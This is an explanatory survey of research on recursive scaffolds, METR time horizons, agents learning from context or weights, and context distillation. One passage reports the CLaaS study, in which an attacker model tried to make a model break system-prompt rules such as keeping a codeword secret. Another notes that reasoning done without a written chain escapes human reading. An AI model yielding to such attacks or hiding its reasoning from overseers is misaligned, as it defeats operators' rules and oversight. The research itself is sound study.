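|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Scaffold without calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
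| Scaffold without calls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the gain came from moving the text out of the context. The documents were too long for either model's window, but GPT-5 scored 88% on them without making any calls. OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant, scored 94% with the same model when it could read the documents from a file. Calls mattered more when the answer depended on every line or pair of lines. But the test on pairs had only 20 questions, so the rise from 58 to 76 with deeper recursion is uncertain.

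Deeper recursion often made Qwen3-Coder's results worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which each level of helpers could repeat. As with steps in a chain, the chance of success falls with each helper the task needs. If a task needs ten helpers and each has a 95% chance of returning a usable answer, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

The scaffold also helped a newer model, GPT-5.2, on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many interdependent parts. With the scaffold, the model's overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93%, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to 5.6%. Adding hints about how to break up the problems raised the overall score to 65.6%, so choosing the parts accounted for much of the remaining difficulty.

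### A reproduction with deeper calls

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the scaffold with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In one test, the models had to find a phrase hidden in a long text. The other was a version of the test in which nearly every line mattered, with shorter inputs.

| Score | DeepSeek, hidden phrase | Kimi, hidden phrase | DeepSeek, every line | Kimi, every line |
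|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| One level of calls | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Two levels | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

With two levels, models sometimes made redundant calls to check answers they already had. DeepSeek once spent more than 12 minutes on a simple comparison of how often two labels appeared. Kimi sometimes returned Python code instead of the answer. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. DeepSeek's average time on the hidden-phrase test rose from 3.6 seconds when it worked alone to 89 seconds with one level and 345 seconds with two.

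The slowdown is clear, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the table suggests. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so a drop from 60 to 55 is a difference of one question. DeepSeek scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, even though it had found the answers, so its rise to 42.1 does not show that recursion helped it reason. All the inputs in the every-line test had at most 65,536 tokens, and a scaffold for very long prompts helps little when the prompt already fits in the context window.

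None of these models had been trained to use the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model using it. Within the same scaffold, the trained version did better by a median of 28% across the four tests and ran more than three times as fast, partly because it made fewer mistakes. The examples came from unrelated tasks, which suggests that the model had learned to manage calls in general. Some of the failures Wang saw may therefore have been due to a lack of practice.

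### Problems longer than those in training

The three researchers who proved the recursion theorems and a fourth colleague asked whether hiding irrelevant text also changes what a model learns (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*). They trained small six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7.

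One version learned from the whole calculation written as a single chain. The other learned from the same calculations but saw only the current subproblem and the answers to any smaller subproblems it had called. Both were almost perfect on problems like those in training, but the single-chain version failed quickly on longer ones.

| Length of calculation, compared with the longest in training | Single chain | Recursive |
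|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

With ten possible last digits, 10% is about what guessing would give. The recursive version did worse on the longest calculations because some of their subproblems were also longer than any in training.

A single chain contains all the information available to the recursive model, and Yang and colleagues prove that a slightly larger transformer reading the chain could imitate the recursive one exactly. The chain model could therefore have learned the right method, but easier methods were also available. In one experiment, the researchers arranged the training problems so that a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. When this pattern no longer held, the chain model still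 copied that number 93% of the time and was right only 7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the number, was right 87% of the time.

They also prove a general version of this result. Suppose the chain model has learned a rule that fits the training data and is simpler than any rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then the model must fail on at least one subproblem from its training data when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, its rule would also work on the subproblems alone, and a rule that reads only the current subproblem would not need to be more complicated.

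These were tiny networks trained for a single task, and the training data already divided each calculation into the right parts. A large model has to find the division itself, and GPT-5.2 needed hints to do so. Still, the result complements that of Sinha and colleagues by showing that earlier text can mislead a model even when every line of it is correct.

### Twelve hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task agents can complete, mostly in software. It first times skilled people on each task, then runs the agent on it several times and fits a curve of success against human time. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

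| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. By November it had added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described progress as rapid but increasingly hard to measure.

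A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so sorting customer messages in batches would not count as a long task, however many calls it took.

The scores don't fit the simple formula well. If longer tasks only contained more steps with the same chance of error, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it is usually four to ten times as long, and METR's risk report of May 2026 put the two at about 12 hours and 1.5 hours. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance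 of success, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Most failures therefore seem to come from something the model cannot do rather than from random slips that a retry would fix.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI in other ways too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as those taking 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

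Agents do less well on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do. Part of the difference comes from how METR times people. Its testers are new to each task, so a task that takes them 12 hours may take someone who knows the project much less time. METR's original tasks also have clear goals that a program can check. Its November update included some that need more judgment, such as designing a new evaluation of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's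 staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### How much is due to chaining

METR's figures cannot separate the effect of chaining from that of training, because METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model. Testing models without letting them write any reasoning gives a rough way to separate the two. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, found that the time horizon of models tested this way has doubled about once a year.

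METR's horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about seven and a half doublings in just under three years. At one doubling a year, better single-pass answers would account for nearly three of these doublings, and the other four and a half would depend on chaining. This estimate is crude because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

Chaining alone does not explain those four and a half doublings. Programs could already run GPT-4 in a loop in 2023, and it still managed only four-minute tasks. The biggest change since then is that developers have trained models to reason at length, use tools and recover from mistakes. Chaining makes it possible for agents to work on tasks of several hours, but training probably accounts for most of the growth since 2023.

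The newest models are also becoming less dependent on written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's time horizon without a chain at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is uncertain because the model solved so many of the test tasks. The same researchers had expected models to take until the end of the decade to reach 30 minutes. The model did much better than earlier ones on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as following a series of references from one entry to the next. This is consistent with the theorems, since a network of fixed depth can still handle short sequences. However, a model can now do some work without writing it out that people could once read in its chain of thought.

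## Which route improves a deployed agent most?

An agent that works for one company uses the same codebase, database or set of apps every day, so its experience with one task could help with the next. Nearly all such agents already run in a loop, so the remaining choice is whether to put that experience in the context or the weights.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far. It tests Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to resolve 22 reported problems in xarray, a Python library, and complete 21 file-handling tasks in simulated apps. It also had to measure temperatures and melting points in 22 simulated laboratory tasks, and repair 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

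The agent made 16 attempts at each task before learning from any of them, and only these attempts counted towards its score. It then learned from the attempts and their results, made one or two more rounds of 16 attempts to gain experience, and moved on to the next task. The score therefore measured how much earlier tasks helped with new ones. In the banking test of notes described earlier, by contrast, agents repeated tasks after receiving the answers. The agent went through the tasks in five different orders with each method.

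### Twenty points from context, eight from training

The context methods kept full records of past attempts, including everything the environment returned, in up to about 76,000 tokens of context. They differed in whether they kept failed attempts, and in whether they dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones once that space was full. The weight methods trained a LoRA, either with rewards or by self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions it makes when it also sees feedback or a successful attempt. The context rows below show the best context method, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding records once the space was full.

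| Success rate | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Reward training | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and reward training | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

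Even the worst context policy averaged 43.5%, well ahead of reward training. The agent also needed little text to improve. When it kept failures as well as successes, its context filled up after about four of the xarray tasks and held records of only three. With those records it solved 35.6% of the tasks, compared with 13.4% without them.

The advantage of using both routes is less certain. Adding reward training to the best context policy raised the mean by about two points. It helped in four of the five task orders, but the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.7, so chance could explain the average. The evidence is stronger across all four policies, since reward training raised the mean under each. Under one, it raised success from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two larger environments,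 though the researchers ran those in only one task order.

Self-distillation may have done badly partly because it involved fewer weight updates. It made only three updates from 48 attempts per task, while reward training made eight from 32.

The experiment also differs from most jobs because it used 32 graded attempts at each task, whereas a company's agent normally does a task once. The repeated attempts favoured this kind of reward training, which has to compare several attempts at the same task. The best context policy kept at most one success per task, so it might work with far fewer attempts.

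### Fewer lookups, but also fewer checks

With past attempts in its context, the agent worked more quickly. It searched the xarray code less often, almost stopped looking up how the apps worked, and surveyed the laboratory fewer times. Even its successful attempts took fewer steps than before. Reward training alone did little to change these habits.

The agent also began to skip steps that the current task still needed. In the database environment, it could test a query before submitting it. On the last task of one run, it did so in all 16 attempts without learning and all 16 after reward training, but in none of the 16 with past attempts in its context. All 48 attempts failed because the grader required the rows in an order that the task had not specified. Testing would not have helped, but the agent could not have known that when it skipped the test.

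Skipping a check did more harm in one of the app tasks, where the agent had to split a \$119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the shares from three roommates. In one attempt with context alone, it asked each roommate for \$31.25 and submitted. In one attempt with reward training as well, it calculated the correct share of \$29.75 and read back the three requests before submitting. The agent passed all 16 attempts with both context and reward training, compared with 10 with context alone.

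This was part of a general pattern. With both routes, the agent's lookups stayed low, but it more often reran a test after editing code and inspected an app's final state before finishing. In the database tasks, it tested its queries less and less at first, then almost as often as it originally had. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the examples in context encourage shortcuts, and that reward training discourages the ones that fail. Self-distillation did not consistently restore the checks. Its teacher also relies on examples in context, so the teacher may take the same shortcuts.

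The researchers have not shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes. On another database task, the agent with context and reward training tested its query every time but passed only 2 of 16 attempts. With context and self-distillation, it never tested the query and passed 6. The researchers propose experiments that force or prevent checks. If forced checks help, a company may not need reward training to get them, because the scaffold could refuse any submission the agent has not tested.

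### Larger models that learn only from context

Most commercial agents use models with far more than nine billion weights. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on sequences of related tasks, though without changing their weights. Experts helped check six environments in which each task reveals something useful for later ones.

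In one environment, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with unhelpful table names and odd conventions, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of these queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, tables get new names and columns get new formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. In another, the agent monitors radio signals and has to remember transmitters that are temporarily silent.

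A strong model may score well on such tasks without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every task, and defined the gain as

$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{experience}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where each $\bar r$ is an average reward and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible one. If the average rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%.

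| Gain from experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | 20.2% | – |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | – |
| Coding assistant (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |

Most of the memory systems did worse than keeping the full history. Mem0 was the exception, doing about as well at the same cost. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as GPT-5.4 with its full history. Several of these figures are uncertain by four points or more, and GPT-5.4's gain with its full history is uncertain by nine. The sequences also had only tens of tasks, so they barely tested the limits of the context window.

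Even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often kept early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong, and in the environment built on medical studies they learned almost nothing. Weight updates might close some of the gap, but Asawa and colleagues didn't test any.

### When past examples do not help

Weight updates clearly performed best in an experiment in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). In each of 100 scenarios, Qwen3-8B had to follow a different set of rules in its system prompt, such as never revealing a codeword and always answering in formal English. Another model had three tries per scenario to make it break a rule, and learned from its results.

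Without learning, the model resisted 27.2% of the attacks. With past attacks and their results in its context, it resisted 24.1%. Two kinds of reward training raised the rate to 43.9% and 49.0%, and self-distillation raised it to 75.2%. These final scores include scenarios the model had trained on. On scenarios the model had not yet reached, self-distillation's lead over context was smaller, at 61.2% to 28.3%.

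According to Fallah and colleagues, examples in context help the attacker more than the defender, because the attacker needs only one working trick while the defender has to obey every rule in a combination it has not seen. An example of an old attack on a codeword does little to help a model that now has to refuse requests for code. But the scenarios all call for a general habit of prioritizing the system prompt over the user's message, and training can strengthen that habit without relying on any particular example.

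The context method was also at a disadvantage. It had room for only 20,000 tokens, and its records included the attackers' messages and the verdicts but not the model's earlier answers. The self-distillation teacher saw successful answers where there were any, and the context method in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed whole attempts, including successes. A fairer test would have given the defender its best past answers too.

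The difference in training may explain why self-distillation did so well in one study and so badly in the other. Fallah and colleagues kept each record available for up to 50 updates. When they discarded records after one update, the final score was only 45.3%. Mirtaheri and colleagues made a single update from each round of attempts. The feedback after a failed defence also always included the same advice, to prioritise the system prompt, whereas a successful xarray fix mostly contains details of one bug.

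### New subjects and changed facts

Changes in the world can also make earlier experience useless or wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods under several kinds of change, mostly on Qwen3-8B.

The first test covered three unrelated subjects in sequence: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. GEPA, in which a model studies failed answers and rewrites the prompt, improved performance on the finance questions by almost 40%. Nearly all of that improvement disappeared when GEPA then rewrote the prompt for biology. ACE had the same problem to a lesser degree. Only one method, a form of distillation that keeps the model close to its previous version, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

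Each method in the test had to carry one prompt or playbook from subject to subject. A company could avoid much of the loss by keeping a separate prompt for each subject and having the scaffold choose between them. That is harder when the subjects overlap or when nobody knows in advance which one a customer will ask about.

The second test kept to one subject whose facts changed over time. The researchers collected facts that changed in Wikipedia over three successive months, 500 a month for training, and tested the model on changed and unchanged facts, with scores from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most changes, scoring 0.24 in the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The distillation method that had done best on the three subjects was slow to pick up the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reward training gained 1.6 points on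 average over the untrained model, and 6.2 in its best month, without a similar drop on unchanged facts.

Harrington and colleagues conclude that reward training is best at updating facts, but the differences look smaller in their follow-up. There they excluded edits that changed only an entry's wording or format, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. The damage to unchanged facts then largely vanished for the distillation method too, but that method still didn't learn the changes. On the last month's changes, reward training and one other weight method each scored about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, which is a small improvement on 50 questions.

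The weight methods also trained very little, going through each month's facts once in about 16 updates. In the experiments with invented facts described earlier, O'Neill and colleagues found that a model needs varied examples of a fact to use it well. Distillation may therefore teach a model new facts better than this test suggests.

A third test had unreliable feedback. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days, training on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. With reward training, the model became less accurate on both past and future years, presumably because the training reinforced lucky guesses. GEPA and ACE also got worse at predicting future years. The distillation method's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but the final score can be based only on the 50 reports for 2020. Random guessing would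 get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time, so the rise may be due to chance.

Only the fourth test involved agents, which carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%. Fine-tuning produced the larger gain, but the smaller model learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, so the two results do not show which route is better.

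### Improving the prompt and the weights together

Several groups now combine the routes. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated between GEPA and reward training. GEPA first produced several prompts, each good at different problems. The model then attempted every problem with a mixture of these prompts, and the usual reward training adjusted its weights. After six updates, GEPA revised the prompts to suit the changed model, and the cycle repeated.

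On two of three tests, this method needed a third as many updates to reach the best score that reward training achieved alone. On the third test, mathematics, it needed about 70% as many. The researchers also fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off.

| Estimated final accuracy | Reward training | Reward training and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
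| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Prompts helped most when the model rarely succeeded. In one experiment, the model almost never managed at first to find a path between two points in a network. Reward training alone made no progress for about 250 updates because there was hardly anything to reinforce. GEPA could use failed attempts to improve the prompt, because the feedback showed where each path went wrong. Its prompts led to a few successes, and the combined method began to improve after about 50 updates. Worked examples helped in a similar way in Qu's experiments with strings of digits.

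The combination also adapted better when the task changed. After 200 updates on checking claims, the researchers switched the model to predicting the output of programs. Over the next 200 updates, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 21.1% with reward training alone, and reached 39.8% with the combination. Prompts can hold task-specific instructions, so less of that specialisation has to go into the weights.

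The scaffold can be improved along with the weights. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternated between training small Qwen models and having another model rewrite the scaffold, the program around them. When the task was to answer questions with a search tool, rewriting the scaffold matched the best result of weight training with 6% as many attempts, not counting the work of the model that did the rewriting. It also raised the share of searches that found the answer from 27% to 61%.

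In mathematics the result was the reverse. In 96% of its answers, the model kept writing until it ran out of space, and no change to the scaffold could stop it. Rewriting the scaffold alone gave an accuracy of 0.4%, weight training alone 15.4%, and short alternating rounds of both 24.8%. Completing all the training before rewriting the scaffold gave only 15.6%. Kim and colleagues report the highest test score from each run, so these figures are all somewhat optimistic.

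Alternating can also make an agent much worse. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried it with long phases on simulated household tasks. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5%. In one case, a bug stopped the scaffold from recording that the agent had cleaned a sponge, so it kept sending the agent back to clean it. An earlier version of the model had finished the same task in 14 turns with this scaffold. The later version used all 50 allowed turns with the scaffold but needed only 14 without it. The model had also deteriorated, perhaps because it had been learning from attempts that the scaffold had spoiled. When Wu and colleagues trained the model and the scaffold's writer on the result of the same attempts, success reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training the weights alone and 80.5% for improving the scaffold alone.

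### Why the answers differ

The experiments require different kinds of learning. An agent that uses the same app again can copy a working command from its context. A model that never stops writing, or that obeys the wrong person, has a problem that affects every task, and examples of other tasks do little to correct it. This difference would explain why context did well in the xarray, app and laboratory tasks, and training did well in the mathematics and attack tests.

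The length of the task sequence also matters, because context can help on the very next task while training builds up slowly. Suppose context raises success from 30% to 50% almost at once and keeps it there, while training adds half a percentage point per task. Training reaches 50% at the 40th task, but its average over the whole sequence doesn't reach 50% until the 80th. Three of the four environments used by Mirtaheri and colleagues had 21 or 22 tasks. The fourth, the database, had 44, and there reward training alone finished slightly ahead of the best context policy. That fits the argument, but the database also allowed only five turns per attempt, so there was less exploration for context to save.

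Model size could change the result in either direction. A larger model probably makes better use of the examples it reads, but it also succeeds more often, which gives reward training more successes to learn from. Most of the models in these training experiments had nine billion weights or fewer, and the study with the largest models did no training.

The quality of feedback affects both routes. Reward training needs grades that are usually right. Context can include written explanations as well as grades. Self-distillation can also use written feedback, but it depends on the model understanding that feedback correctly.

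A decisive comparison would run a small and a large model through several hundred related tasks, far more than the context window can hold. As in the main study, it would score the agent on each task before the agent learned from it, but it would allow only one attempt per task. Every method would get the same past answers and feedback and the same total compute, including the compute used to reread old attempts on every call. Some grades would be wrong, and some rules would change partway through. The researchers would tune each method on different tasks beforehand and include a context method whose scaffold enforces checks. They would report success over time instead of one average, because a company that plans to use an agent for years cares more about its performance on the 500th task than on the fifth.

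## Can a change made by one route be moved to another?

In the experiments on agents, self-distillation trained a model to perform as it did with extra text in its prompt, but without that text. How much is lost in such a conversion depends on its direction, so a company can't count on starting with the easiest route and switching later without loss. Researchers best understand how to move a prompt into the weights.

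### A training step inside one layer

Some researchers think that a model reading examples is already doing a kind of training. In a very simple case, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed exactly how this could work. The context holds $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its output $y_i$, and the model has to predict the output for a new input $x$. The ordinary approach is to fit a rule $y = Wx$ by gradient descent, the method of small weight changes that lower the loss. Starting from $W = 0$, one step on the squared error gives

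$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^T, \qquad \Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^T x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. An attention layer can compute the right-hand formula without changing any weights. For each earlier token, it measures how well that token matches the current one, then adds up the tokens' contents in proportion to the match. Here the match is $x_i^T x$ and the content is $y_i$.

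Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and $\eta$ is 0.4. The gradient step gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The attention layer computes match scores of 3 and 6. Its prediction is $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6)$, which is also 6.

When the researchers trained such layers on random problems of this type, the layers behaved almost exactly like one gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one gradient step on such data.

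Real language models are much more complicated than the layer in the proof, which leaves out softmax, the function that turns matches into shares that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of in-context learning. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, went further and described in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning, because the two behaved similarly on real tasks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disagreed. They found that in LLaMa-7B, examples in the prompt and gradient descent on the same examples changed the output probabilities in different ways. They also objected that earlier experiments had trained models specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models pick up the ability from ordinary text. They consider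 the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

### A different set of weights for every token

A more recent result holds for real models, but it shows less. After attention has mixed in the context, each layer passes the result through ordinary weight matrices. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $a_C$ the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out that the layer will give the same result without the context if its first matrix $W$ changes by

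$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^T}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because then $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. A further correction handles the part of the attention output that bypasses the matrices. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended this to the designs of Gemma, Llama and most other current models. They removed the prompt from Gemma 3, changed the weights of every layer to compensate, and got the same choice of token at every step when they computed with enough precision.

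However, the formula has a whole matrix of free numbers to match one vector, so a solution nearly always exists. Finding it requires first running the model with the prompt, and the next token needs a new solution. Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as steps of gradient descent, but concede that any series of weight changes can be written that way. Goldwaser and colleagues say their result does not show that a model runs such a learning algorithm.

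A prompt is therefore equivalent to a different set of weights for each token, while fine-tuning has to find one set that works for all of them. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 queries and nearly reproduced the context's effect on new queries, but only in a one-layer network trained on linear regression.

### Training a model to act as if it had read the prompt

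For language models, the usual way to find one set of weights is context distillation. To move the shop's returns policy out of the prompt, a developer would:

1. collect or generate many questions that customers might ask about returns;
2. let the model answer each one with the policy in its prompt;
3. train a copy, which sees only the question, to give the same probabilities for each token of the answer.

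With $c$ for the policy, $x$ for a question and $y$ for an answer, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average difference in log-probability between the two models on the first model's answers. It is zero only if the copy, with its new weights $\theta_c$, behaves exactly like the original with the policy.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used the on-policy form, in which the prompted model grades the copy's own answers. The prompt was an expert's answer to the same question instead of a fixed policy. With the expert's answer in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool in 100% of cases, compared with 42% without it. The researchers read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the model was not just copying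 the expert's answer.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Indirect questions, such as which countries required international aid in 2025, did not mention the new facts but could not be answered without them.

| | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
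| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

After self-distillation, the model did almost as well as when it read the article. O'Neill and colleagues got much worse results from similar methods, but they added facts one at a time. The self-distilled model learned all the articles together, from a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles.

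The method needs a model that is good at learning from its prompt. It did worse than supervised training on a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training. It can also transfer too much, since trained models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

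### Learning faster and forgetting more

When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills but supervised training did not. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for a closely related method, in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback. The researchers trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order, and compared the method with reward training.

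Self-distillation learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, it scored 56.4% on AIME problems, compared with 44.7% for reward training and 32.7% for the untrained model. By the end of the sequence, its AIME score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the untrained model. When the teacher was updated slightly at every step to follow the student, performance fell almost to zero after the third stage. Reward training finished above the untrained model in every category.

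The researchers attribute this to the teacher passing on its habits along with its correct answers. Suppose a model gives a right answer in one wording 25% of the time, the same answer in another wording 25% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The smallest change that makes it right 90% of the time raises each wording to 45%. A teacher that has read a solution in the first wording might use that wording 85% of the time and the other 5%. The success rate is the same, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.80 instead of 0.37. *Denser ≠ Better* proves that matching such a teacher never requires a smaller change than the minimum for the same success rate, and usually requires a larger one. Other studies have linked larger changes of this kind to more forgetting.

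Both papers may be right. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with imitation of fixed answers, while the later study compared a closely related method with reward training, which tends to make smaller changes. The size of the changes self-distillation makes could fall between those of imitation and reward training. Neither experiment tested all three on the same sequence.

### Weights in a fifth of a second

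Distilling each new document separately is slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce a LoRA from a document in one step. The target model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, reads the document once, and the second network computes the LoRA from the numbers each layer produces. The second network learned from a very large collection of documents and questions to make the target model answer with the LoRA as it would with the document in its context.

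The researchers compared the result with distillation on questions that combine facts from long documents. Scores are percentages of the model's score with the documents in its context.

| | Score | Time per update | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds | 79 GB |
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds | 60 GB |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 seconds | 8 GB |
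| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds | 12 GB |

The third row is an ideal case, since a company cannot know every question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would outperform their method if it used hundreds or thousands of questions, but distillation with 100 questions already took more than ten minutes per passage. They also suspect that the second network works as if every later question will be about the document, which would be a problem for an assistant that handles many subjects.

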